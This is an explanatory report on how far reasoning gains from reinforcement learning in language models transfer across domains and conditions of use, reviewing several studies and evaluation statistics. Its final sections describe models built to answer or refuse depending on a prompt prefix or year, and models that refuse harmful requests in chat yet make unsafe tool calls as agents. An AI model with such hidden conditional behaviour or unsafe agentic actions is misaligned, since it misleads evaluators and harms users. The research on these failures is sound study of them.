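In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 training examples from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a short program does without running it) and tabular tasks (answering questions about tables). They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B-Base. Training in other domains consistently improved performance on mathematics, code and science. Performance on logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved little unless the model had trained on them, although training in other domains modestly improved the larger model's performance on tabular tasks.

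They present the matrix as a heat map with colours scaled separately for each test, so the colours rank the kinds of training within one test, but a warm cell in one column may represent a smaller gain than a cool cell in another. They also picked each copy's checkpoint by its average score on the same 13 tests that fill the matrix. The checkpoint for a copy trained on tables was therefore picked partly for its maths score, which may inflate the results off the diagonal.

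The choice of training problems within a domain also matters. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B model for 200 steps on their full set of maths problems, then repeated the run with mostly hard ones.

| Test | All maths problems | Mostly hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| AMC (maths) | 52.1% | 58.4% |
| AIME24 (harder maths) | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 11.1% | 10.7% |
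| HiTab (tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0% | 35.5% |

Training on harder maths problems raised maths scores but lowered the HumanEval coding score by 9 points. Whether maths training helps with code therefore depends on which maths problems are used.

Cheng and colleagues made another comparison relevant to the Sudoku developer's claim. They trained a 7B model on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, and compared it with three models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, two mainly on maths and one on science and related subjects. On new zebra puzzles, their model scored 39.4% and the other three scored 1% or less. The scoring gave partial credit, so even in a puzzle with 15 houses, the largest size their generator makes, a random arrangement would get about one entry in 15 right, or 7%. Scores near zero therefore suggest that the other models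 seldom produced a complete, readable answer, so the gap can't all be due to weaker deduction.

### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, draw a more hopeful conclusion about transfer between domains. Their library has over 100 task generators with automatic checkers, grouped into domains. They trained each copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one domain and tested it on others.

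| Test | Before | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | 52.9% | – | 45.6% |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% | – | 16.4% | – |
| ARC (grid patterns) | 6.5% | 4.2% | – | – | 4.3% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Games | 8.4% | 9.2% | – | 7.6% | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | 23.2% | – | 6.8% |
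| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | 28.9% | 22.5% |

Stojanovski and colleagues report 16 pairs, of which 13 improved and three got slightly worse. They call this strong evidence that the training develops transferable reasoning abilities. They take the 13.3-point gain on cognition after logic training as a sign that the two domains share underlying mechanisms.

The table has no diagonal, so it doesn't show how much training in a domain improves scores in that same domain. This explains much of the difference in tone between the studies. Without knowing what training on cognition tasks would have added, a reader can't tell whether the 13.3-point gain on them is most of the possible gain or a small part of it. In Yang and colleagues' study, puzzle training raised the logic score by a similar 12.8 points, but the abstract calls transfer to logic negligible because logic training added 76.6. Stojanovski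 and colleagues did run a separate experiment within domains, training on some tasks and testing on a held-out one, with gains of 2 to 12 points. Those figures can't fill the diagonal because they come from different tests. For example, the starting score for arithmetic was 89.7% in that experiment and 29.6% in the cross-domain one.

The cognition row also weakens the explanation based on logic, because training on games raised the score by 13.1 points, about as much as training on logic did. The model trained on games also gained 21.8 points on algebra, although it had made little progress at the games themselves, so it cannot have transferred much skill at games to algebra. It more likely learned general habits such as the answer format, which the training rewarded directly, as in the Countdown experiments.

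On the sceptical reading, reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already had from pre-training, and gains in other domains appear where it already had relevant abilities. Much of the Reasoning Gym table fits this reading, since its largest gains are in algebra, geometry and arithmetic, the same part of the matrix that improved readily in the other two studies. The gains on cognition and graphs fit less well, unless pre-training covered those tasks better than their names suggest. Neither reading predicts transfer between every pair of domains, and some systems show almost none, such as the planning model that stayed near chance on unseen planning domains.

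### Does transfer go to what pre-training already covered?

Cheng and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, as do Yang and colleagues, who say they did not separate it from other causes, such as knowledge the domains share or how the training algorithm behaves.

Cheng and colleagues gave their models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. On AIME24, the untrained 7B model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so training had made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve many new problems. On zebra puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead. One would expect this pattern if pre-training had covered competition maths and mostly missed large zebra puzzles. But the trained 32B model stayed ahead on AIME24 too, and the result also depended on the sampling settings.

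Differences in transfer might reflect how difficult the tests are rather than how common their domains are in pre-training. Within mathematics, training on other domains raised scores a good deal on the easier tests but much less on AIME24. Mathematics is common in pre-training, but that can't explain a difference between mathematics tests. The tests that gained least, such as ARC-AGI and predicting program outputs, also had the lowest starting scores. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though, because the geometry test in Reasoning Gym started at 0.8% and gained 22.3 points from training on algorithms.

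Comparing two models on the same test holds the questions fixed. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3B models on their algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested both on MATH, an outside benchmark. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 45.1% to 46.2%. They started at similar levels, so the difference in gains comes from something about the models or how they were trained. Pre-training is an obvious candidate, but the two also differ in their earlier post-training, and Llama was trained for 800 steps and Qwen for 600.

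None of these studies measured how often each domain occurred in pre-training. A researcher could measure this for a model whose training data are public, then choose common and rare domains with similar starting scores and compare how much they gain from the same training in some other domain. Until someone does this, a researcher whose matrix shows the gain can safely claim that logic training raised the model's maths score, but can only guess that it did so because the model applies to maths what it learned from logic.

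### Training on several domains in turn

A transfer matrix shows results for copies of a model that were each trained on one domain. Developers usually train one model on several domains, and the matrix doesn't show how that model will perform. Yang and colleagues also trained models on several domains, but they evaluated them separately, and the scores in those evaluations are at different levels from the ones in their matrix. For example, a model trained only on logic scores 88.1% in the separate evaluations.

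| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Maths, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% | – |
| Science, then maths | 77.8% | 25.4% | – |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

In the matrix, maths training raised the science score by 9 points. Here, maths training after science training lowered it by 13. The starting model's science score was too low to fall much, but the model already trained on science had a higher score to lose. Researchers who claim that one domain helps another therefore have to state what the model had learned before.

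The order of training made a large difference even to the domain trained last. A model trained on logic after science and maths scored only 63.8% on logic, 24 points below a model trained on logic alone. Mixing the domains avoided most of the damage. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that training on a uniform mixture of six domains worked about as well as, or better than, training on each one separately. Yang and colleagues give no error margins in their tables, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap between an average of 56% for the worst order and 72% for the mixture is unlikely to be due to chance.

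### RLVE and the number of training families

A matrix of four or six domains is a small sample of what a model might meet. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses many more units, each smaller than a domain. Its 400 hand-built "environments", which this report calls task families, each have a prompt template, a checker and a program that generates problems of one kind. They include sorting a list, integrating a function, Sudoku and many tasks adapted from programming contests, which the model has to solve without running code. Training begins at the easiest level of each family and adds a harder level once 90% of the model's attempts at the current top level are correct.

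Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 randomly chosen problem families and took 50 problems from each to make a 2,500-problem test. From the remaining 350 families they formed four training sets, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest had only multiplication. The next added division, sorting, and a number game based on Euclid's algorithm. The other two had 16 and 256 families. They trained four models on each set under identical conditions. One was a base model with 7 billion parameters, and the other three had 1.5 billion parameters and different amounts of earlier post-training. All four models were more accurate on the held-out families with each larger training set.

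A single family can supply unlimited problems, so the models with small sets of families were limited by variety rather than by the amount of data. The experiment supports the claim that adding training families improves this kind of model on new families from the same collection. The claim extends to the rest of the collection because the researchers chose the 50 families at random.

The evidence for broader transfer is weaker. The same team wrote the training and test families in the same style, with similar templates and answer formats, so a model can benefit from getting used to that style. Some held-out families also appear, from their names, to have close relatives in training. The test includes "SkyscraperPuzzle" and "CountdownClose", and the set of 256 training families includes "SkyscraperSumPuzzle" and "CountdownEqual". Suppose a held-out family has one close relative among the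 other 350. A training set of k families drawn at random contains that relative with probability k/350, which is under 5% for 16 families and 73% for 256. Models trained on larger sets would then do better partly because they had seen more near-copies of the test families. Reporting results separately for held-out families with and without a relative in training would distinguish this effect from the benefit of variety.

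The experiment also used only one set of families of each size. The one-family set was multiplication, and another family might have taught the models more. Repeating the experiment with different random sets would show how much the results depend on which families are chosen.

### The run on all 400 families

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained on all 400 families, including the 50 they had previously held out, which left none for testing. They therefore used six outside benchmarks: two years of AIME, OlympiadBench and a 500-problem version of OMEGA for mathematics; LiveCodeBench for code; and BBEH for logical reasoning. The starting model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had already had more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving. Training it on the 400 families for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score by 3.37 percentage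 points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing its original training for 3,600 GPU-hours.

This result supports a different claim, that training on the collection improves the model's average score on maths, code and reasoning tests. Other people wrote those tests, which removes the worry that the model only learned the collection's house style. But the experiment used only the full collection, so it can't show that the number of families caused the gain, and the held-out experiment can't show that its benefit reaches outside benchmarks. Neither experiment tested the combined claim that more environments produce more general reasoning. The benchmarks' domains also weren't new to the model, because its earlier post-training had included mathematics, code and logic.

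The comparison with 0.49 also favours the 400 families, because it sets fresh data against data the model had little left to learn from. Zeng and colleagues ran a fairer comparison starting from another model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. After the same number of steps, training on the 400 families gave an average score about 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K, a large set of maths problems. Scores were higher on code, logic and most of the maths tests.

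Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) obtained smaller gains from a similar approach in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*. They trained two 14B models on 300 environments of their own and tested them on six outside benchmarks. Ordinary training on the separate environments added 0.6 points to one model's average and 1.3 to the other's. They also chained environments together, so that the output of one became the input of the next, or asked the model to work out which order of steps would produce a given result. With the same number of training problems and training steps, this added 3.1 and 2.3 points. Chained problems built from only 50 environments did about as well as 300 separate environments. How a developer combines environments may therefore matter as much as how many there are.

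### A skill in name only

Outside tests are especially important when the training data are named after a broad ability. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know, including when they are mistaken. In a typical test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether reinforcement learning could teach theory of mind to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 900 training examples from each of three datasets: HiToM (stories made from templates), FANToM (conversations that people join and leave) and ExploreToM (stories designed to be difficult). They trained on every combination of the three and held out a fourth dataset, OpenToM, along with a set of FANToM questions that are answered with a list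 of people instead of a choice between two answers.

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (held out) | FANToM lists (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted to reason step by step) | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| HiToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
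| All three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

The first three columns form a transfer matrix within what is supposed to be one skill. Scores rose by at least 27 points in every diagonal cell and fell in every cell off the diagonal. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, close to the untrained model's 59.2%. Training on FANToM's two-choice questions did not help with list questions about the same conversations. The untrained model scored 27% on the two-choice questions, far below chance, so part of the 65-point gain may have come from the model no longer favouring the wrong answer.

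HiToM's first-order questions ask what A believes, its second-order questions ask what A believes that B believes, and so on. After training on orders one to three, the model scored 94.2% on the held-out fourth order, up from 34.2%, but only 73.3% on the first. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it was exploiting regularities in the templates that become more useful in longer questions. A tester who held out only harder instances would have seen just the fourth-order gain and reported that the model had learned to reason about nested beliefs.

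A model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 85.8% on them, but its first-order score fell from 65.8% to 35.0%. Anyone who can work out what A thinks B thinks C thinks D believes should be able to say what A believes, so the drop suggests that the model didn't learn a general procedure. The drop is stronger evidence of this than doing better on harder questions than on easier ones, since a learner with a general procedure might find all the orders equally easy.

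The training therefore supports claims such as "answers HiToM's template questions" or "answers FANToM's two-choice questions". Calling this "theory of mind" overstates what the model learned. Sarangi and Salam's title is also broader than their experiment, because it refers to small language models in general and they trained only one.

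## What general-capability suites can support

Developers often run a newly trained model on a general-capability suite, a collection of benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The Sudoku developer could use one to check that puzzle training didn't make the model worse at other things, or to show that it made the model better at them. These uses need different statistics, because the first requires showing that any loss is small and the second requires showing that the gains extend beyond the benchmarks in the suite.

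### Ruling out damage

Suppose the model's score on a suite falls from 80.0% to 79.2% after training, and the standard error of the change is 0.7 points. The 95% interval for the change is −2.2 to +0.6 points, so a loss of 2 points is consistent with the data. Developers often describe a result like this as "no significant change", because the interval also includes zero. Damage is even easier to miss with a small suite. If the score had fallen by 4 points with a standard error of 3, the change still wouldn't be significant, although the data would be consistent with a loss of 9 points.

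A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the loss is small. Medical researchers use such tests when a cheaper or safer drug only has to work nearly as well as the standard one. Before the test, the developer chooses a margin δ, the largest loss they would accept. If d is the measured change and SE its standard error, the model passes if

d − 1.645 × SE > −δ.

The left side is the one-sided 95% confidence bound. A model whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. In the example, the bound is −0.8 − 1.645 × 0.7, a loss of about 1.95 points, so the model passes with a 2-point margin and fails with a 1-point margin. The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose a margin that lets the model pass and justify it afterwards.

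A model fails the test when the data can't rule out a loss larger than the margin, so failing doesn't show that training did damage. A model can also pass despite a statistically significant loss. For example, if its score on a very large suite falls by 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.1, the upper bound on the loss is 0.66 points, which is within a 1-point margin.

The margin determines how many questions the suite must have. If training leaves accuracy unchanged, the model has an 80% chance of passing when the standard error is about the margin divided by 2.5, which is 0.8 points for a 2-point margin and 0.4 for a 1-point margin. Suppose both versions of the model answer the same n questions, and one answer in ten changes, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The standard error is then about √(0.10/n), or 0.7 points for 2,000 questions, which is small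 enough for the 2-point margin. The 1-point margin would require about 6,200 questions. If each version had answered a different 2,000 questions, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points, and the model would have failed even with the 2-point margin.

Because an average can hide a large loss on one benchmark, the developer should also set a margin for each. If the model must pass on every benchmark, each test can keep the same confidence level, but the model is less likely to pass overall. Suppose training did no harm and the model has an 80% chance of passing on each of ten benchmarks. If those chances are independent, it has an 11% chance of passing on all ten. The developer therefore needs more questions per benchmark or wider margins.

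### What a higher average shows

A claim of broad improvement covers tasks outside the suite, so the benchmarks have to be treated as a sample, as task families were earlier. Suppose the average on ten benchmarks rises by 3 points, with a standard error of only 0.4 from the choice of questions. If the gains on the ten benchmarks have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error from the choice of benchmarks is 6/√10, or 1.9, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 7.3 points. The developer can say that the average rose on these ten benchmarks, but can't be confident that it would rise on another ten.

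Even that interval assumes a random choice of benchmarks, but suites consist of benchmarks that are well known and easy to score. This favours exams, mathematics and code over tasks without an answer key, such as giving advice. For example, the gain from RLVE's 400 families was an average over six benchmarks in mathematics, code and logical reasoning.

Well-known benchmarks are also likely to lie within the training distribution. Developers have good reason to include exam-style questions in pre-training or post-training, and practice of this kind explained most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU and GSM8K. A higher suite average may therefore reflect practice on its tasks. Overlap can also weaken a check for damage. Developers often mix general data into narrow training to preserve the model's old abilities. If those data resemble the suite, the model may keep the abilities the suite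 tests and lose others.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can hardly distinguish between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that this tends to happen within one to three years. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, with the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty but a steeper curve. The last two rows below apply the formula to higher capabilities.

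| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

A model whose capability rises from 145 to 150 gains 24 points on ARC-AGI, but one that rises from 165 to 170 gains only about 1. If training lowered a model's capability from 170 to 165, its ARC-AGI score would likewise fall by only about a point, well within a 2-point margin. A saturated suite can therefore make a harmful training step look safe. So can a suite that is far too hard, because a model that already fails almost every question has little left to lose. Measuring gains and checking for losses both require benchmarks on which the starting model scores somewhere in the middle.

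### Trained, held-out and general tasks

One design combines a suite with tests nearer to the training data. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) used an early version of it in *AgentTuning*. They wanted to make Llama 2, an open model, better at agent tasks without weakening its general abilities. They collected 1,866 records of mostly successful attempts at six agent tasks, such as shopping online and querying databases, with GPT-4 acting as the agent in most of them. They post-trained Llama 2 on a mixture weighted 20% to these records and 80% to ordinary chatbot conversations.

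They tested the model on the six trained tasks, six other agent tasks and four general benchmarks. For comparison, they trained other copies on only one of the two kinds of data. The table gives average scores for two model sizes, scaled so that the average model in the study scores 1 on each task.

| Model and training data | Trained tasks | Held-out tasks | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, original | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
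| 13B, agent records only | 1.57 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 13B, conversations only | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 13B, mixture | 2.11 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 70B, original | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 70B, agent records only | 2.47 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 70B, conversations only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 70B, mixture | 2.55 | 1.40 | 0.96 |

The 13B model trained only on agent records improved greatly on the trained tasks but lost most of its ability on the others. Training on the mixture of agent records and conversations raised its held-out score to 0.78, but conversations alone raised it to 0.81, so the agent records can't explain the gain. They evidently did help the 70B model, which scored 1.40 with the mixture and 0.98 with conversations alone.

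Part of the 70B model's improvement probably came from making fewer basic errors. More than a third of its held-out gain over the original model came from MiniWoB++, where its success rate rose from 0.7% to 60.7%. The original 13B model scored 19.6% on that task, so the original 70B model probably wasn't failing for lack of ability. Zeng and colleagues analysed errors on three of the trained tasks and found that the original models often repeated themselves or took invalid actions.

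The researchers had also tried eleven mixtures on a 7B model and kept the one that did best on the held-out tasks, so these were validation tasks in the sense used earlier.

They concluded that the trained models performed on par with Llama 2 on general tasks, but did not state a margin or a standard error. The changes from the original models were as follows.

| General benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
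|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.7 points | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | +1.5 points | −3.6 | −2.1 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | −3.1 points | −5.1 | +5.0 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.41 |

The 13B model got worse on all four benchmarks. The 70B model's general average rose by 1%, but its MMLU score fell by 2.6 points. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. If the researchers used them all, the standard error of that change is at most about 0.6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The 13B model's loss on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, is also more than twice its standard error. Both models would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin for each benchmark. The 70B model's results support the claim "better at these agent tasks, better at maths word problems and somewhat worse at exam questions".

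### Does one general ability lie behind the scores?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If a single ability determined how well a model does on every benchmark, a few benchmarks would be enough to measure it. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the models' rankings on two kinds of task averaged 0.64. In earlier work on 591 models from the same public leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac identified a factor common to all the tests, which they named "Artificial General Ability". It accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

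Kearns argues that such a factor mostly stands in for the models' size, since larger models do better at almost everything. The usual method, factor analysis, assumes that

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of test scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L gives how much each score depends on each ability, and e contains errors specific to each test. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, the abilities depend partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve.

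In the first of two experiments, Kearns compared this model with ordinary factor analysis. The ordinary method found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation shared by the tests. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory.

The experiment doesn't establish that size was responsible. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included, so changing the shape of the curve had broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor, and after Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48. All three factors in the structured model rise with size, so a more general ability could still explain them.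 The number of abilities found seems to depend considerably on the choice of statistical model.

In the second experiment, Kearns left out each kind of task in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and predicted the scores of the best fifth of models on the one left out. Kearns mainly compared this method with one that summarises the scores without allowing for test-specific errors.

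| Method | Average squared error on the task left out |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Summary without test-specific errors | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than its main rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a fair coin would give at least 12 heads in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. One task, which lists what a person did during a day and asks when they could have gone somewhere else, accounts for 70% of the difference between the two averages. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Both methods did much better than size alone, so scores on some tasks help predict scores on others. But all the tasks come from one multiple-choice benchmark, and Kearns notes that the results may not carry over to other formats.

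Even a strong general factor wouldn't settle the Sudoku developer's question. The correlations are calculated across thousands of models that differ in size, data and training, and many of those differences affect every task. They don't show what happens when a developer trains one model on one kind of task. The 13B model trained only on agent records improved almost eightfold on the trained tasks, while its score on general tasks fell by about three-quarters.

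### Testing related and unrelated abilities

A developer can make a claim about an ability more convincing by predicting which other scores should correlate with it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends making these predictions before building the benchmark. A nomological network is a theory's account of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. Freiesleben takes his example from a leading theory of human intelligence, in which reasoning consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing sequences and judging syllogisms, and people who reason well also tend to have good working memory.

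Researchers then check the predictions across many models. Scores should correlate for abilities that the theory connects, such as reasoning and working memory (convergent evidence), but not for abilities it treats as separate, such as reasoning and emotional intelligence (discriminant evidence). If reasoning scores correlate just as strongly with scores for all the other abilities, the benchmark may be measuring something broader, such as skill at following instructions.

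One objection is that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need revising, but prefers to start from it because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense. If the scores contradict the theory, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because machine-learning researchers have less experience than psychologists in validating tests. This is a reasonable place to start, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark could keep a wrong theory indefinitely.

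Discriminant evidence is hard to get for language models because almost all their scores rise together. In Kearns's data, the correlations between pairs of tasks were all positive, ranging from 0.11 to 0.93. It is more realistic to predict that related abilities will correlate more strongly than unrelated ones.

The Sudoku developer can apply the same idea to changes in scores, and might predict before training that scores will rise on deduction problems in ordinary prose and stay level on questions about capital cities. If the geography score rises just as much, the model has probably learned something about answering test questions in general, as with the control benchmarks used to study contamination. A prediction that a score will "stay level" needs a margin in both directions. With a change of −0.8 points and a standard error of 0.7, the 90% interval runs from −1.95 to +0.35 points,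 within a margin of 2 points either side of zero.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many people still want a single number for comparing models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of "general capability", according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the formula above for expected scores, and estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which limits the effect of saturation.

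Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index, and scores other models relative to these two. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7), and o3, released four months later, scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The index is useful for tracking progress over periods when individual benchmarks become saturated. However, its formula gives each model a single capability value, so a model with a higher index has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The formula can't represent one model being better at mathematics and another at programming, except by treating the differences as noise. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which help with such comparisons.

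This assumption matters for a model with narrow training. If practising grid puzzles raised only the model's ARC-AGI score, its index would probably still rise, and so would its expected score on every other benchmark. The developer would have to check the actual scores to see that nothing else had improved.

*General capability*, a sceptical essay, compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals between scores. A rise from 130 to 135 may therefore not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 155. Epoch AI has a chart that converts the index back into expected benchmark scores, which are more concrete but still only measure performance on benchmarks. Epoch AI describes the work behind the index as "just an early attempt" at stitching benchmarks together.

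### A claim limited to cybersecurity

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much narrower comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compares the best closed models with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. On 70 tasks covering particular skills, such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking codes, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

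AISI tested only cybersecurity. It concludes that recent open models lag by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, and states that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". Expecting a similar gap in programming, for example, would be a guess based on other models, whose scores in different subjects usually rise together.

AISI also limits its claims within cybersecurity. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. When a model gets stuck partway through an attack, AISI says it can't tell from the result whether the model lacked the cyber skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also doesn't use the result to predict whether future open models will match the large gains that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Measuring how far open models lag in general would require repeating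 the comparison in other domains.

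## When the conditions of use differ from the test

A model can perform differently on the same tasks it was tested on when the conditions of use change. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the tools, the harness, the people using the model, and whether it answers in a chat or acts on its own. For example, the Sudoku developer's test uses one fixed prompt, which sets out the grid as nine lines of digits. A visitor to a puzzle site might paste the same grid into the middle of a chat, and an agent might come across it while filling in a web page.

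Let A(Q, k) be the model's expected performance on tasks Q under conditions k. If the test used tasks T under conditions t, and the claim covers tasks C under conditions u, then

A(C, u) = A(T, t) + [A(C, t) − A(T, t)] + [A(C, u) − A(C, t)].

Held-out families and domains help estimate the first bracket, the step to other tasks. They give no information about the second bracket if every test item uses the same conditions.

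### Models built to fail under another prefix

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models for which the second bracket is as bad as it can be. They took 375 multiple-choice science questions and made two versions of each, one starting with "Distribution: A" and the other with "Distribution: B". They wrote sample answers to every version for two characters, which gave 1,500 examples. Alice answers the A questions correctly and refuses the B questions, while Bob does the reverse.

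After training on these examples, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, then answered or refused accordingly. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%. Accuracy on the same questions with the B prefix fell from 40% to zero. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect.

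The reward explains the collapse. If the model answers as Alice with probability w, its average reward is

w × r(Alice) + (1 − w) × r(Bob),

where r is each character's average reward on the training questions. Bob refuses every A question and earns nothing, so training pushes w towards 1. Alice's refusals on B questions cost nothing because the training contains no B questions.

A developer who validated this model on new A questions would see a gain of 23 points and no sign of the failure. Testing on new families of questions would also miss it if they all carried the A prefix. The model could still answer the questions, so the failure isn't a loss of knowledge. The effect also appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the prefixes with different tasks, reading comprehension for one character and science questions for the other.

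In another version, the prefixes were years and the characters stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026 improved accuracy on each year, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who kept adding last year's tasks to the training data would therefore see accuracy on those tasks improve each time and still have a model that failed on next year's. However, the researchers had built in the 2027 failure, because none of the three characters ever answered a 2027 question.

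The main experiment proves that training can improve a model under one condition while ruining it under another, and that in-distribution tests can miss the damage completely. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers themselves wrote the refusals into the examples. They call such models "existence proofs" and acknowledge that natural failures may look quite different. Estimating the frequency requires testing models that nobody designed to fail.

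### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

In safety training, for example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and have mostly tested this in conversation. An agent can also do harm through a tool call, a structured command that the harness carries out, such as a bank transfer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes misaligned behaviour in the company's own agentic tests largely to this difference. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was chat data without agentic tool use. The company says this had been enough for models used mainly in chat, but not for agentic settings.

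Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the difference for five open models. They wrote requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to every model both in plain chat and with tools available. A program then checked every tool call against 20 rules, such as a ban on requesting protected health data. Their main measure is the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The last column of the table is calculated from their other figures.

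| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made fewer unsafe tool calls on the requests it had refused in chat, so a chat refusal is some evidence of how a model will behave with tools. For Qwen, however, the difference was small, and a developer who reported only its 75% refusal rate would mislead readers about how it behaves with tools.

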